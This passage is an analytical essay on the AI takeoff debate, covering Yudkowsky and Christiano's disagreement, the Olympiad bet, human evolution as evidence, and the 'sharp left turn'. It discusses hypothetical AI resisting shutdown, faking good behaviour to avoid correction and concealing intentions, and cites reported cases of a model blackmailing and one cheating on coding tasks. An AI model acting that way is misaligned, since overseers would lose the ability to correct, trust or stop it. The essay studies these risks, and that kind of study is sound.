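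Yudkowsky gave more than one reason to expect a short time, and they don't all support the threshold view. He described the decisive system as the first to scale well with computing power, the first to have the real core of generality, or the first to pass a multiplication factor of 1. The last phrase comes from nuclear physics, where a reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 more but grows without limit if the average is 1.001. Self-improving AI might pass a similar point, but it could do so with a large collection of separately learned skills. Of the three descriptions, only the core of generality involves separate competences integrating into a general planner.

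Growth needn't be fast after the factor passes 1, either. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes nearly 700 generations to double. That is still quick in a reactor, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. A generation of AI systems might take weeks or months to design and train, so the change would be sudden only if the factor soon rose well above 1 or the generations became much shorter.

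Commenting on the debates afterward, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI safety, pictured Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality" in which an AI that gets close enough to the edge falls in and improves catastrophically. Yudkowsky accepted the image but distinguished two events that might come at almost the same time. In the first, which he and Tallinn agreed to call the slide, performance rises quickly just because developers use more computing power or train for longer. The second, the edge, is the point from which an AI can climb to superintelligence by itself, and the fall comes after it.

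Yudkowsky was much more confident about the fall than about the rest. He was sure that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would be over the edge. He thought a less capable AI might be too, if it could think fast, read its own code and experiment on copies of itself, but he was less sure at lower levels of capability. He didn't expect the fall to take years, though he thought the slide could last months or even a couple of years. Tallinn doubted that the edge was very sharp, partly because board-game programs had taken decades to get through the human range. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol was the best argument for a relatively slow transition.

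Yudkowsky also gave Tallinn a list of stages that bears most directly on agency. A system at the first stage only repeats behavior that worked before. At the second, it can choose a new action because its model of the world predicts that the action will work. Systems at later stages plan over longer periods, hide their actions from people, and finally hide their thoughts. He thought the step from the first stage to the second, essentially from heuristics to planning, was one of the two sharpest. But he agreed that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan in board games and Atari games, had already taken it, although its models didn't generalize much. If so, planning can exist in a narrow form for years, and the list gives no reason to think that it becomes general all at once.

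### Why they couldn't agree on a bet

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people with Christiano's views. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries, and the income from coding tools, but Yudkowsky mostly declined.

Part of the trouble was that Yudkowsky's theory was about the end of the process, and he didn't claim to know much about the years before it. For most questions about the next three years, he would have extended the existing trend, as Christiano would. He expected some trends to break sharply upward but couldn't say which, just as he couldn't have picked Go in 2015. Cotra suggested betting on a basket of benchmarks, which wouldn't have required him to pick one, but they never agreed on the terms.

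Economic impact would normally be the best general measure of whether AI was having a large effect, but it didn't help settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep even very capable AI out of housing, medicine and much else, so a lack of economic impact wouldn't count against him. And if he was right about how things would end, nobody would survive to pay out a bet. Christiano seems right to conclude that if two theories make the same predictions until the end, neither has a better track record before then.

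Yudkowsky and Christiano did name some evidence that would favor one view over the other. Yudkowsky said that if spending on single AI projects passed $50 billion, an observer should start to lean a little toward Christiano's view. He said spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano would move toward Yudkowsky's view if AI looked very smart but added little economic value, or if performance departed sharply from its usual relationship with model size.

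They also disagreed about what language models were missing. Yudkowsky predicted that GPT-3's successors would need at least one major change in architecture (how the network's parts fit together) before they really understood what was going on. Christiano thought larger networks and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. When Christiano listed possible changes, Yudkowsky called several of them large, and Christiano replied that by this standard the field was already making more than one large change a year.

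### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best high-school students try to solve six problems over two days. According to the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the AI had to be built before the contest and win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under conditions that included time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano explained on the market page that he had started below 4% but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. The hardest problem usually meant problem 6,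 with exceptions that depended on the subjects of problems 3 and 6.

An AI won gold in 2025, the last year that counted. That July, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Neither solved problem 6, so Christiano's other prediction was correct. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. They solved problem 6 that year but failed problem 3, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule.

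Christiano had said in advance that if Yudkowsky won, he should get one bit of credit. A bit corresponds to a factor of two, and Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. Someone who had trusted the two men equally as forecasters should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about 0.13 bits, because both had expected that outcome.

This tells us much more about how fast AI was improving than about a core of general intelligence. Christiano treated it as evidence about speed, having written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. Yudkowsky had thought a gold medal more likely than Christiano did, but not because he expected an AI to have the core by 2025. He had agreed with Ngo that mathematics is probably shallower than science. Ngo had gone further and predicted that AI could do mathematics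 with shallow methods, as it had with Go, although it would need new techniques.

The gold medal also fits Christiano's general picture, because a slightly worse system came first and missed gold by one point. Progress was fast, but he had allowed for fast progress on tasks that had attracted little investment, and he expected AI to take years rather than decades to go from the level of an average high-school student to that of an Olympiad medalist.

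### How the two positions have aged

Already in 2021, Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's, and especially for that of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had more or less predicted it. AI was advancing faster than Yudkowsky had expected, and writing like GPT-3's turned out to need shallower thinking than he had expected. He still didn't think a much larger GPT-3 would reach human level, and he doubted that a GPT-5 with the same design but more layers and more training would write correct scientific papers.

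Language models now prove new theorems and work through long software projects, so learning by example has gone well beyond the limit Yudkowsky described to Ngo. Developers have kept the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. This is closer to what Christiano expected, since reinforcement learning changes the training objective. It also resembles a possibility that Yudkowsky found hard to believe but couldn't rule out, that a system could be a skillful scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

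A defender of the core could say that reinforcement learning supplied it. But then it arrived over several generations of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, as the piecemeal view predicts. Or the core could still be missing, and today's models could be the most impressive shallow systems yet. Nothing so far rules this out, but Yudkowsky expected the core to be necessary for much that models can already do, and every task that AI masters without it is one fewer that we need the core to explain.

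Spending has also moved closer to what Christiano expected. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. That is ten times the amount Yudkowsky named, though it isn't quite the single project he had in mind, because the data centers will also serve customers and train many models.

Christiano's more specific predictions have done worse. He guessed that income from AI coding tools would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. If that began in 2022, the income would be at most about $80 million a year by 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of 2025. He also expected competition to shrink Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, but the company's profit margins grew. These errors suggest that a crowded, well-funded field can still produce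 much larger gains than he expected and that a leader can stay ahead in it for years, though they don't show that AI has a core of generality.

Christiano's most awkward prediction was about AI research. Yudkowsky asked him what shouldn't happen before world output had doubled within a four-year period, and one of his answers was automated researchers that could carry out machine-learning experiments from 2020 without human input. AI agents can now do many such experiments, but the world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate. Christiano had allowed for developments like this at the start of a four-year doubling, so his forecast could still come true if growth accelerates very soon. If it doesn't, Yudkowsky was right that AI could become very capable before it had much effect on world output, even if it did so without the core he expected.

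## Does human evolution show that general intelligence arrives suddenly?

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a core of general intelligence is the contrast between humans and chimpanzees. Step by step, the argument from this contrast to AI goes as follows:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and their genes still differ only slightly.
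2. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same structure.
3. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, including many things that evolution never selected for.
4. So a small change to the design of a mind can bring a huge, general gain in ability.
5. AI developers could come across a change like this, and their systems would then become far more capable over a short stretch of progress.

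### How much did individual minds change?

Geneticists who compared the human and chimpanzee genomes in 2005 found about 35 million single-letter differences, or 1.2% of the letters they could line up, and most of these probably have no effect. But the percentage is a poor measure of how far a design has changed, because a small genetic change can have large effects, just as editing one line of a program can change everything the program does.

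The claim about brains is better supported. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. This doesn't obviously help the threshold view. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Ngo doubts that the basic algorithms of thought changed much after humans split from chimpanzees, because the two species' brains are so similar and there was so little time. If he is right, humans didn't need a new mechanism to reason about unfamiliar problems.

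The weakest step is the comparison of abilities, because it compares a whole civilization with a single animal. No individual human could build a nuclear reactor without knowledge from earlier generations. A fairer test compares individuals before they have absorbed much of that knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, both groups were right about 68% of the time. On social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a pointing finger, the children were right about 74% of the time and the chimpanzees about half as often. Toddlers are still developing, so this doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well. But it suggests that the earliest large difference between the species is in learning from others.

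Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether this difference affects how skills build up. They gave groups of chimpanzees and groups of three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage built on the solution to the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it. The children taught each other, copied each other and shared their rewards. Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for this process of building on earlier solutions.

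The comparison also leaves out the extinct species between apes and humans. *Homo erectus* had a brain of intermediate size, made stone handaxes and survived for well over a million years. If it were still alive, the gap between apes and humans would look much less like a jump.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano accepts that the human gain was abrupt but denies that AI will repeat it, because developers aim for usefulness and evolution didn't select for it. Ngo (2020) quotes his argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A chimpanzee barely benefits from passing on what it knows, even if its group would benefit enormously, and evolution can't select for skills because later generations will need them. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. He expects AI developers to find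 such changes early. Christiano adds that the target can shift suddenly within a single training run, but he doesn't expect this to happen across the whole field.

Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality. But he thought Christiano had explained the evidence away without deriving what the progress curve for AI would look like. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argued, it produced a brain suited to chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that brain could also master nuclear physics. He concluded that the space of possible designs has places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other ...".

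He also suggested, only as an illustration, what the bump might have been. Chimpanzees may already have perception they can use for imagining, a library of concepts, and memory for events and for skills, and humans may have added some ability to reflect on their own thinking. That would fit the threshold view, but the experiments with children point at least as much toward copying and teaching as toward reflection.

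Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what the speed of culture implies. Christiano said we should expect cultural evolution to overtake genetic evolution when it becomes equally fast, not to start out infinitely fast. He expected AI to overtake human researchers in the same way. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Nobody can name a date, but this doesn't refute Christiano, because one rate can overtake another without anyone knowing when.

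Ngo questioned two claims that Christiano's argument depends on. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful change to their systems. Ngo very roughly estimated the probabilities of these claims at 50% and 30%, which gives a 15% chance that both are true if they are independent.

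On the first point, Ngo considered three reasons why other animals might lack advanced culture. He gave 45% to the possibility that evolution didn't select for cultural skills, since speaking is useless without a listener and listeners may be deceived. This would support Christiano's view, but altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps starting among relatives. Ngo gave 40% to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until a species is already fairly intelligent and sociable, and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve before then. Either would support the case for fast progress in AI, because an important skill could appear or become useful suddenly once others are in place.

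Research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on copying shows how this could work. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of copying lasts an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p) steps. That is 10 steps at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture far more useful without any sudden change in individuals' minds.

On the second point, Ngo suspected that AI researchers would not have predicted the benefits of culture before seeing an example of it. He pointed out that the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. Researchers also leave most of the design to the training algorithm, so they may not be able to aim at the abilities they want. They might instead train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills generalize, as they did in human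 evolution. Much of today's reinforcement learning does this. It uses tasks that a program can score, and developers hope that the persistence and planning it teaches will carry over to other work.

However, Ngo noted a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in animals. An animal has to do everything for itself, while people can supply the abilities an AI lacks. A coding agent that can't plan a project is still valuable if a programmer plans it, so AI with only some of the necessary abilities can have a large effect well before it is general. He called Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and he moved only slightly toward expecting very fast progress.

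### Learning that dies with the learner

Nate Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a point at which AI capabilities generalize far beyond training but alignment does not. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump in capabilities to culture, which passes part of what one generation learns to the next, so learning can accumulate. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit their genes, which natural selection changes only slightly each generation.

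Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture. The calculation supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. It also assumes that one adjustment to one brain is worth as much as a generation of natural selection, which is hard to check. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance 100 times as fast as evolution.

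Pope holds that individual ability rose smoothly as brains became larger and more efficient, but that this made little difference until culture could preserve what individuals learned. On this account, the jump didn't require a sudden improvement in brains. It came when humans began to use an enormous capacity for learning whose results had previously been lost. Pope doesn't give measurements, and nobody can test extinct species, but fossil skulls do show brains growing over more than two million years.

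Pope thinks AI development has no comparable store of unused learning. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training billions of small models, deleting them all and keeping only a slight change to the code. OpenAI did use small models to work out how to train GPT-4, and it predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But Pope doubts that tuning GPT-4's design took as much computing power in total as the final run. Researchers have also tried training processes with an inner and an outer loop. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner loop as on the outer loop, but later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner loop.

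Developers often train a new model from scratch, which wastes what the old one learned. But each model uses much more computing power than the last, so the loss is relatively small. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering everything they learned would therefore help far less than culture helped humans.

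Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to thousands of years of people collecting knowledge about more and more subjects, which in effect broadened the training data for each new generation. On this view, human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to become general suddenly unless its training data also becomes broader.

Pope still allows for rapid progress by two other routes. AI could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply when AI starts to contribute more than people do. Or AI could seek out training data that makes it more capable, for example by running its own biology experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and easier for people to study in advance.

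Pope concludes that if we know what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, human evolution is no evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. This is too strong, because his own explanation seems to include a threshold. Chimpanzees also fail to pass on most of what they learn, so something had to change before humans could pass on what they learned, and Lewis and Laland's result suggests that a modest improvement in copying could have been enough. But AI has already crossed this threshold for passing on knowledge. Developers can copy a network's weights perfectly, and language models begin by learning from a large share of what humans have written down.

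Developers now train models to reason at length, which has reopened part of the question. A model does a great deal of reasoning on a hard problem before its weights change, and a commenter under Pope's essay asked whether this had revived the comparison with evolution. Another commenter replied that training can respond to the content of the reasoning, while evolution has no access to what an animal learned. The model also keeps its weights between problems, whereas every animal starts again from its genes. These are real differences, but a deployed agent loses much of what it works out during a job unless its developer or scaffold saves it. More learning now goes unused than Pope described in 2023, though nobody has shown that the disparity is close to the billionfold one he found in evolution.

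### A designer instead of evolution

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, had already rejected the usual analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In his view, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write for a learning system, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained model. Evolution corresponds at most to an automated search for a few good settings, such as the size of the network. Engineers use automated search for things that are very complicated but take little computation to run, like an image classifier. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run and work by fairly simple principles, so Byrnes expects people to go on designing them by hand. He also agrees that AI doesn't face the problem that held back early culture, when people had no reason to share ideas unless others were listening,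 and vice versa.

But Byrnes (2025) thinks, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, that Pope explains only part of human progress. Progress requires people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope concentrates on passing ideas on, which language models can do. Humans can also judge whether an idea makes sense before anyone tests it. If we locked a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

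Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them a powerful learning algorithm and drives such as hunger and pain, and leaves. When she returns today, their brains are basically the same and nobody has given them better training data, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. If culture had merely given humans access to learning that had been going to waste, progress should have slowed once they had used it up. Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years.

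This is a good objection to the claim that culture was a one-time release. Pope can reply that he never said progress would stop, only that its speed would jump once. But he also expects AI to need new experiments to get far beyond its training data, and on this point Byrnes has the better argument. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and many published results have not yet been analyzed well. So counting an AI's experiments would be a poor way to estimate how far it had got beyond its training data.

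The story of Ev doesn't establish a sudden threshold, though. Byrnes thinks future AI will learn autonomously, without people selecting and preserving its discoveries, and that this will be a major change. But he would bet on a gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years rather than within a single training run. His analogy also places most of the gains in human capability after the design of humans was finished. For AI, this would mean a system that keeps improving through what it learns and does, with no jump when its learning algorithm first works.

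### What one case can support

Human history can look sudden or gradual depending on which process we compare to AI training. If training is like evolution, the last 100,000 years are only 5,000 steps, one per generation, and humans went from stone tools to spacecraft with almost no further design by evolution. If it is like a lifetime of learning, those years contain about six trillion of Pope's brain adjustments along a single line of descent, and most of the progress came near the end, as people built on earlier knowledge. Training resembles evolution because an automatic process shapes the network, but it resembles lifetime learning because it stores knowledge directly in the connections. Neither analogy is close enough for us to estimate how many training steps, or how many generations of models, a similar change would take.

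The human case shows that a mind can be general enough to master subjects its design process never tested, and that this can follow from a fairly small change to an earlier design. But we can't infer from one success how common such designs are, or whether training would reach one through a series of useful intermediate systems. Developers have now trained many networks, and how those networks improve is more direct evidence about the next one than the history of a single species.

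Humans also probably did not cross the threshold in question, from many heuristics to a general planner. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) found that bonobos and orangutans would choose a suitable tool, take it away and bring it back up to 14 hours later to get a reward. This suggests that apes can plan ahead to some extent, so the ancestors of humans probably could too, long before advanced technology existed. Human evolution is better evidence that planners can become far more powerful when they accumulate knowledge than that planning appears suddenly.

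## What does the sharp left turn add to the claim?

Soares also reasons from human evolution, but his main concern is what happens to a system's goals when its abilities spread. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some team will build an AI that works well very far outside its training. He expects it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. Nobody will need to train it for its most skilled feats, just as nobody bred humans for rocket engineering. At the same moment, he predicts, its alignment (how far it pursues what its developers want) will prove shallow and fail to carry over beyond its training.

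### Abilities with the goal left open

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works until one system takes the turn. That system still applies what it learned about not fooling itself, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But it no longer lets people shut it down, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

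He explains the difference by comparing general ability to a well. If developers push a system far enough, it will slide in from almost any starting point, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. Those lessons help equally with any goal, and no similar well draws the system toward the goal its developers intended.

This describes where training leads but not how fast, since a system can move gradually toward the same outcome. Soares writes that capabilities leap forward, but he supports this mainly with the human case, which is weak evidence about speed. He also says that the turn doesn't require an AI to redesign itself, because humans far surpassed other animals without being able to do that. His claim about alignment could hold without any leap. If a system's goals stop matching what people want over ten years, and nobody fixes them,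 the result is as bad as if it had happened in ten days. A system could also become far more capable overnight and keep good goals.

In a follow-up essay, Soares says he expects many of an AI system's gains in ability to come from outside training, as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks. He is answering the objection that, if developers could score behavior perfectly, every training step would teach a system a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve, so ability and alignment would grow together. Soares replies that this assumes all the gains come from training. For example, an agent that works out a better way to migrate databases and saves it in its notes has become more capable without a training step that adjusts its goals. Agents already do this on a small scale. The risk grows with the share of a system's ability that it gains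 this way, and that share could rise slowly.

### Which parts have to be sudden?

In 2022, Google DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues broke the sharp left turn into three claims, with two optional additions to the first.

| Claim | How it could happen | Does it require a fast change? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize to many domains | The system does much of its learning or reasoning outside training, for example in notes to itself | No |
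| Optional: they generalize in all domains at the same time | They all depend on one core of general intelligence | No, they could rise together slowly |
| Optional: they generalize in a sudden transition | Many skills improve steadily but can't be used fully until one missing skill or input arrives | Yes |
| Alignment techniques that used to work stop working | The system gets its new abilities in a new way, and goals have no simple core | No |
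| People can't step in | They don't notice in time, or they notice but can't solve the problem in time | Only if speed is what stops them |

The sudden version is close to the threshold view, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest several things that could be the last component needed. A system might learn how its own training and deployment work and start using this in its plans. It might have a memory that grows until it reaches a critical point. Or it might read an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, and then get a week's worth of thinking from computation that used to provide a day's worth. In this last case the weights don't change, so a safeguard that adjusts them during training would do nothing. Developers have since given models both memory and long written reasoning. Both have made models much more useful, but they improved over successive models.

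Krakovna and colleagues also examined a plan to find a model with good goals before the turn and rely on it to protect those goals during the turn. The model would need to have good goals before it understands its training, because otherwise it might behave well only to avoid correction. Developers would therefore have to start again whenever they found a model that understood its training but lacked good goals.

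The plan also depends on whether capabilities all generalize at the same time. If they do, a model can't reflect on its goals until the turn is under way, which is too late. Krakovna and colleagues think this ability will probably come earlier, because many people who aren't good at planning in general can still predict that going to Las Vegas might make them gamblers. The plan therefore has a better chance if agency develops piece by piece.

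A reader objected that the plan could fail even if the system kept exactly the same goals. It could stop doing what people want because its goals had matched theirs only under the old conditions. Krakovna agreed that this was a significant challenge, but she expected that a model that really wanted to help people would ask them how its goals should apply to new situations. Looking back on the work, she noted that the most widely shared account of AI risk needs capabilities to generalize far and people to fail to intervene, but doesn't need the generalization to be simultaneous or sudden.

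### Learning without new data from people

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes more specifically identifies the turn with autonomous learning, in which a system produces new ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them, without people giving it new data or a better design. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could already do this within that game. It had a perfect simulator of the rules, which always showed who had won. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, can play the same role in mathematics.

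But human mathematicians built their whole subject without proof assistants. They relied on their ability to judge ideas before testing them, which Byrnes calls discernment. Discernment improves as people think about a subject, even if nobody can tell them the right answers. This matters because no program can check a military strategy, a business plan or a moral theory. A skeptic could say that fields like these have made little progress for that reason. Byrnes partly agrees, but he points out that even experimental scientists need discernment to decide what to measure and what the results mean.

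Autonomous learning would also strain a system's goals. Humans invented ice cream, video games and contraception, and then had to choose among options that hadn't existed when their drives evolved. An AI that keeps making discoveries would likewise keep facing choices that nobody had tested it on. This problem would arise at any speed of discovery, though faster discovery would leave people less time to respond.

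Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already combines Byrnes's three ingredients during training. The model generates attempts, a program selects the ones that work, and the adjusted weights preserve some of what the model learned. However, developers choose the tasks, and the method works only where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. When Byrnes wrote his essay in early 2025, models trained this way had also become better at new problems in science and mathematics, though he had heard they had become slightly worse at poetry. He added that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself.

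That changed in 2026, when Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two standard assumptions about how much computation certain basic problems require, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. A proof assistant can confirm that a finished proof is correct, but it can't identify which of many unfinished ideas deserves more work. Models that can find such proofs must therefore have something close to discernment, at least in mathematics.

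They still don't fully match Byrnes's description. People had posed these problems long before, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof, so humans did part of the selecting and building. A deployed model's discoveries also last only if someone saves them or trains a model on them. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of discernment in subjects where even a finished answer is hard to check.

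So far, AI has acquired the ingredients of autonomous learning separately and has progressed furthest where results are easiest to check, as the piecemeal view would predict. Byrnes could reply that the turn will come only when one system has all the ingredients in every subject, perhaps through a new training method. But a reader of *Foom and doom 1*, another of his essays, argued that even a new kind of AI would probably take a while to pass through the human range. In the reader's view, it would at first work only on enormous computing clusters, and could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

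### Do abilities or values generalize further?

Whether it is fast or slow, the turn is dangerous only if abilities carry over to new situations better than good values do. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, explains why they might. Suppose a quirk in the training data teaches a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. Later, the model uses a logarithm to model a suspension bridge in a storm, gets a nonsensical result, and tracks down the mistake. Now suppose its training also taught it to like making people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices this desire, it will judge the desire by the values it already has, and no failed calculation will show that the desire is wrong.

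The essay adds that training may not favor good values in the first place. A model with humanlike empathy might spend time wondering whether working through millions of calculus problems is the best way to do good. A model with a stranger goal that lets it concentrate fully would score slightly higher, though both would have to get better at calculus. Neither problem requires a sudden jump in ability.

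Millidge (2024) takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, arguing that it is usually easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about, just as it is easier to check a proof than to find one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he firmly opposes even though he has no idea how to make one.

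Millidge also points to reward models, which developers train to score a language model's answers according to human preferences. A reward model is often a small addition to a language model, sometimes a single layer. This suggests that learning about the world from human writing already gives a network most of what it needs to judge what people value. An AI that isn't sure whether people would approve of something can also assume that they wouldn't, but no rule that simple helps when it isn't sure how to do something.

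Most of this is compatible with Soares's claim. Millidge's evidence is mainly about whether AI can recognize what people value, but Soares expects a capable AI to recognize it and still pursue something else, as humans can understand evolution and still use birth control. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in a system that learns partly by trial and error. He also warns that a model trained directly against a reward model could find flaws in the reward model. His argument is still good news for developers, who can use an AI that judges well to supervise one that acts well, but it doesn't show that the second AI will want what the first approves of.

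Byrnes thinks the answer depends on how much an AI does without supervision. As long as people check each new idea, they can also give feedback on the new options it creates, and Millidge's argument works well. Most people used language models this way when Byrnes wrote. If an AI learns autonomously, its concepts and options keep changing, and its original motivation has to persist through those changes without human feedback.

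Byrnes doubts that people will stay so closely involved. He thinks AI can't make researchers ten times as productive, or replace them, until it can learn autonomously, so anyone who wants those gains will have to give up much of the supervision. Soares has argued that such an AI would also reconsider its own goals, because making discoveries requires thinking about one's own thinking. Byrnes isn't sure about this step, and an AI might apply its creativity only to the problems people give it. Overall, though, he leans toward pessimism.

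A reader replied that developers give AI a much more detailed picture of human values than evolution gave humans of its "goal". Language models learn from millions of personal stories, court decisions and works of philosophy, and if developers find something missing, they can add it when they train the next model. Byrnes answered that the behavior of today's models can't settle whether this is enough, because the turn hasn't happened yet. He may be right, but a theory is hard to dispute if nothing that happens before the turn can count against it.

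### What could count against it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, and they wrote the essay to answer critics who think the company's work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should make predictions about existing systems, because nobody can test it in time if it makes predictions only about superintelligence.

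Soares had discussed this problem in 2022. He said that if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as other questions, he wouldn't treat it as much evidence either way. He expected models to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and thought this would give people a false sense of security. But he said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain capability thresholds without a turn. He couldn't say what those thresholds were, but hoped to recognize them when he saw them. He admitted that skeptics would probably stay skeptical until it was too late, because most of the early evidence he expected had already appeared.

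Saying beforehand what won't count as evidence is better than explaining it away later. But Soares can't specify the threshold, so no one else can use it as a test. Proving a famous conjecture, for example, may or may not be one of the milestones he had in mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat some current behavior as support for their view. Barnett and colleagues report that the book's online appendix lists six examples of AI with alien drives, including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. But the appendix calls a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the bad behavior is recognizably human, and that by the appendix's reasoning, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone.

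It makes sense to treat the two kinds of behavior differently, because we learn more about a model when it misbehaves despite being trained not to than when it does what training rewarded. But the examples show only that training can leave unwanted drives in place, not that these drives will take over as the model becomes more capable, which is what Soares's claim requires.

The book's main argument doesn't depend on a sudden change. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have to align an AI before it can kill everyone, and that the alignment has to hold once it can. Nobody can safely test the alignment at that point. They compare this to making a coworker the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse real power over a country. He may behave well only because the townspeople can still stop him.

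Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. Yudkowsky responded that even if AI moves smoothly from being unable to take over to being able to, its alignment still has to carry over. In the discussion under the essay, Barak argued that there will be a series of AIs, progressing from short coding tasks to the work of an intern, then a manager, and perhaps a mayor, with real power at every stage. For the danger to stay hidden, every one of them would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks we would see failures of growing size long before a catastrophe, so a bad outcome would mean that people had wasted many chances. Barnett and colleagues similarly expect AI to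 spend time in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world.

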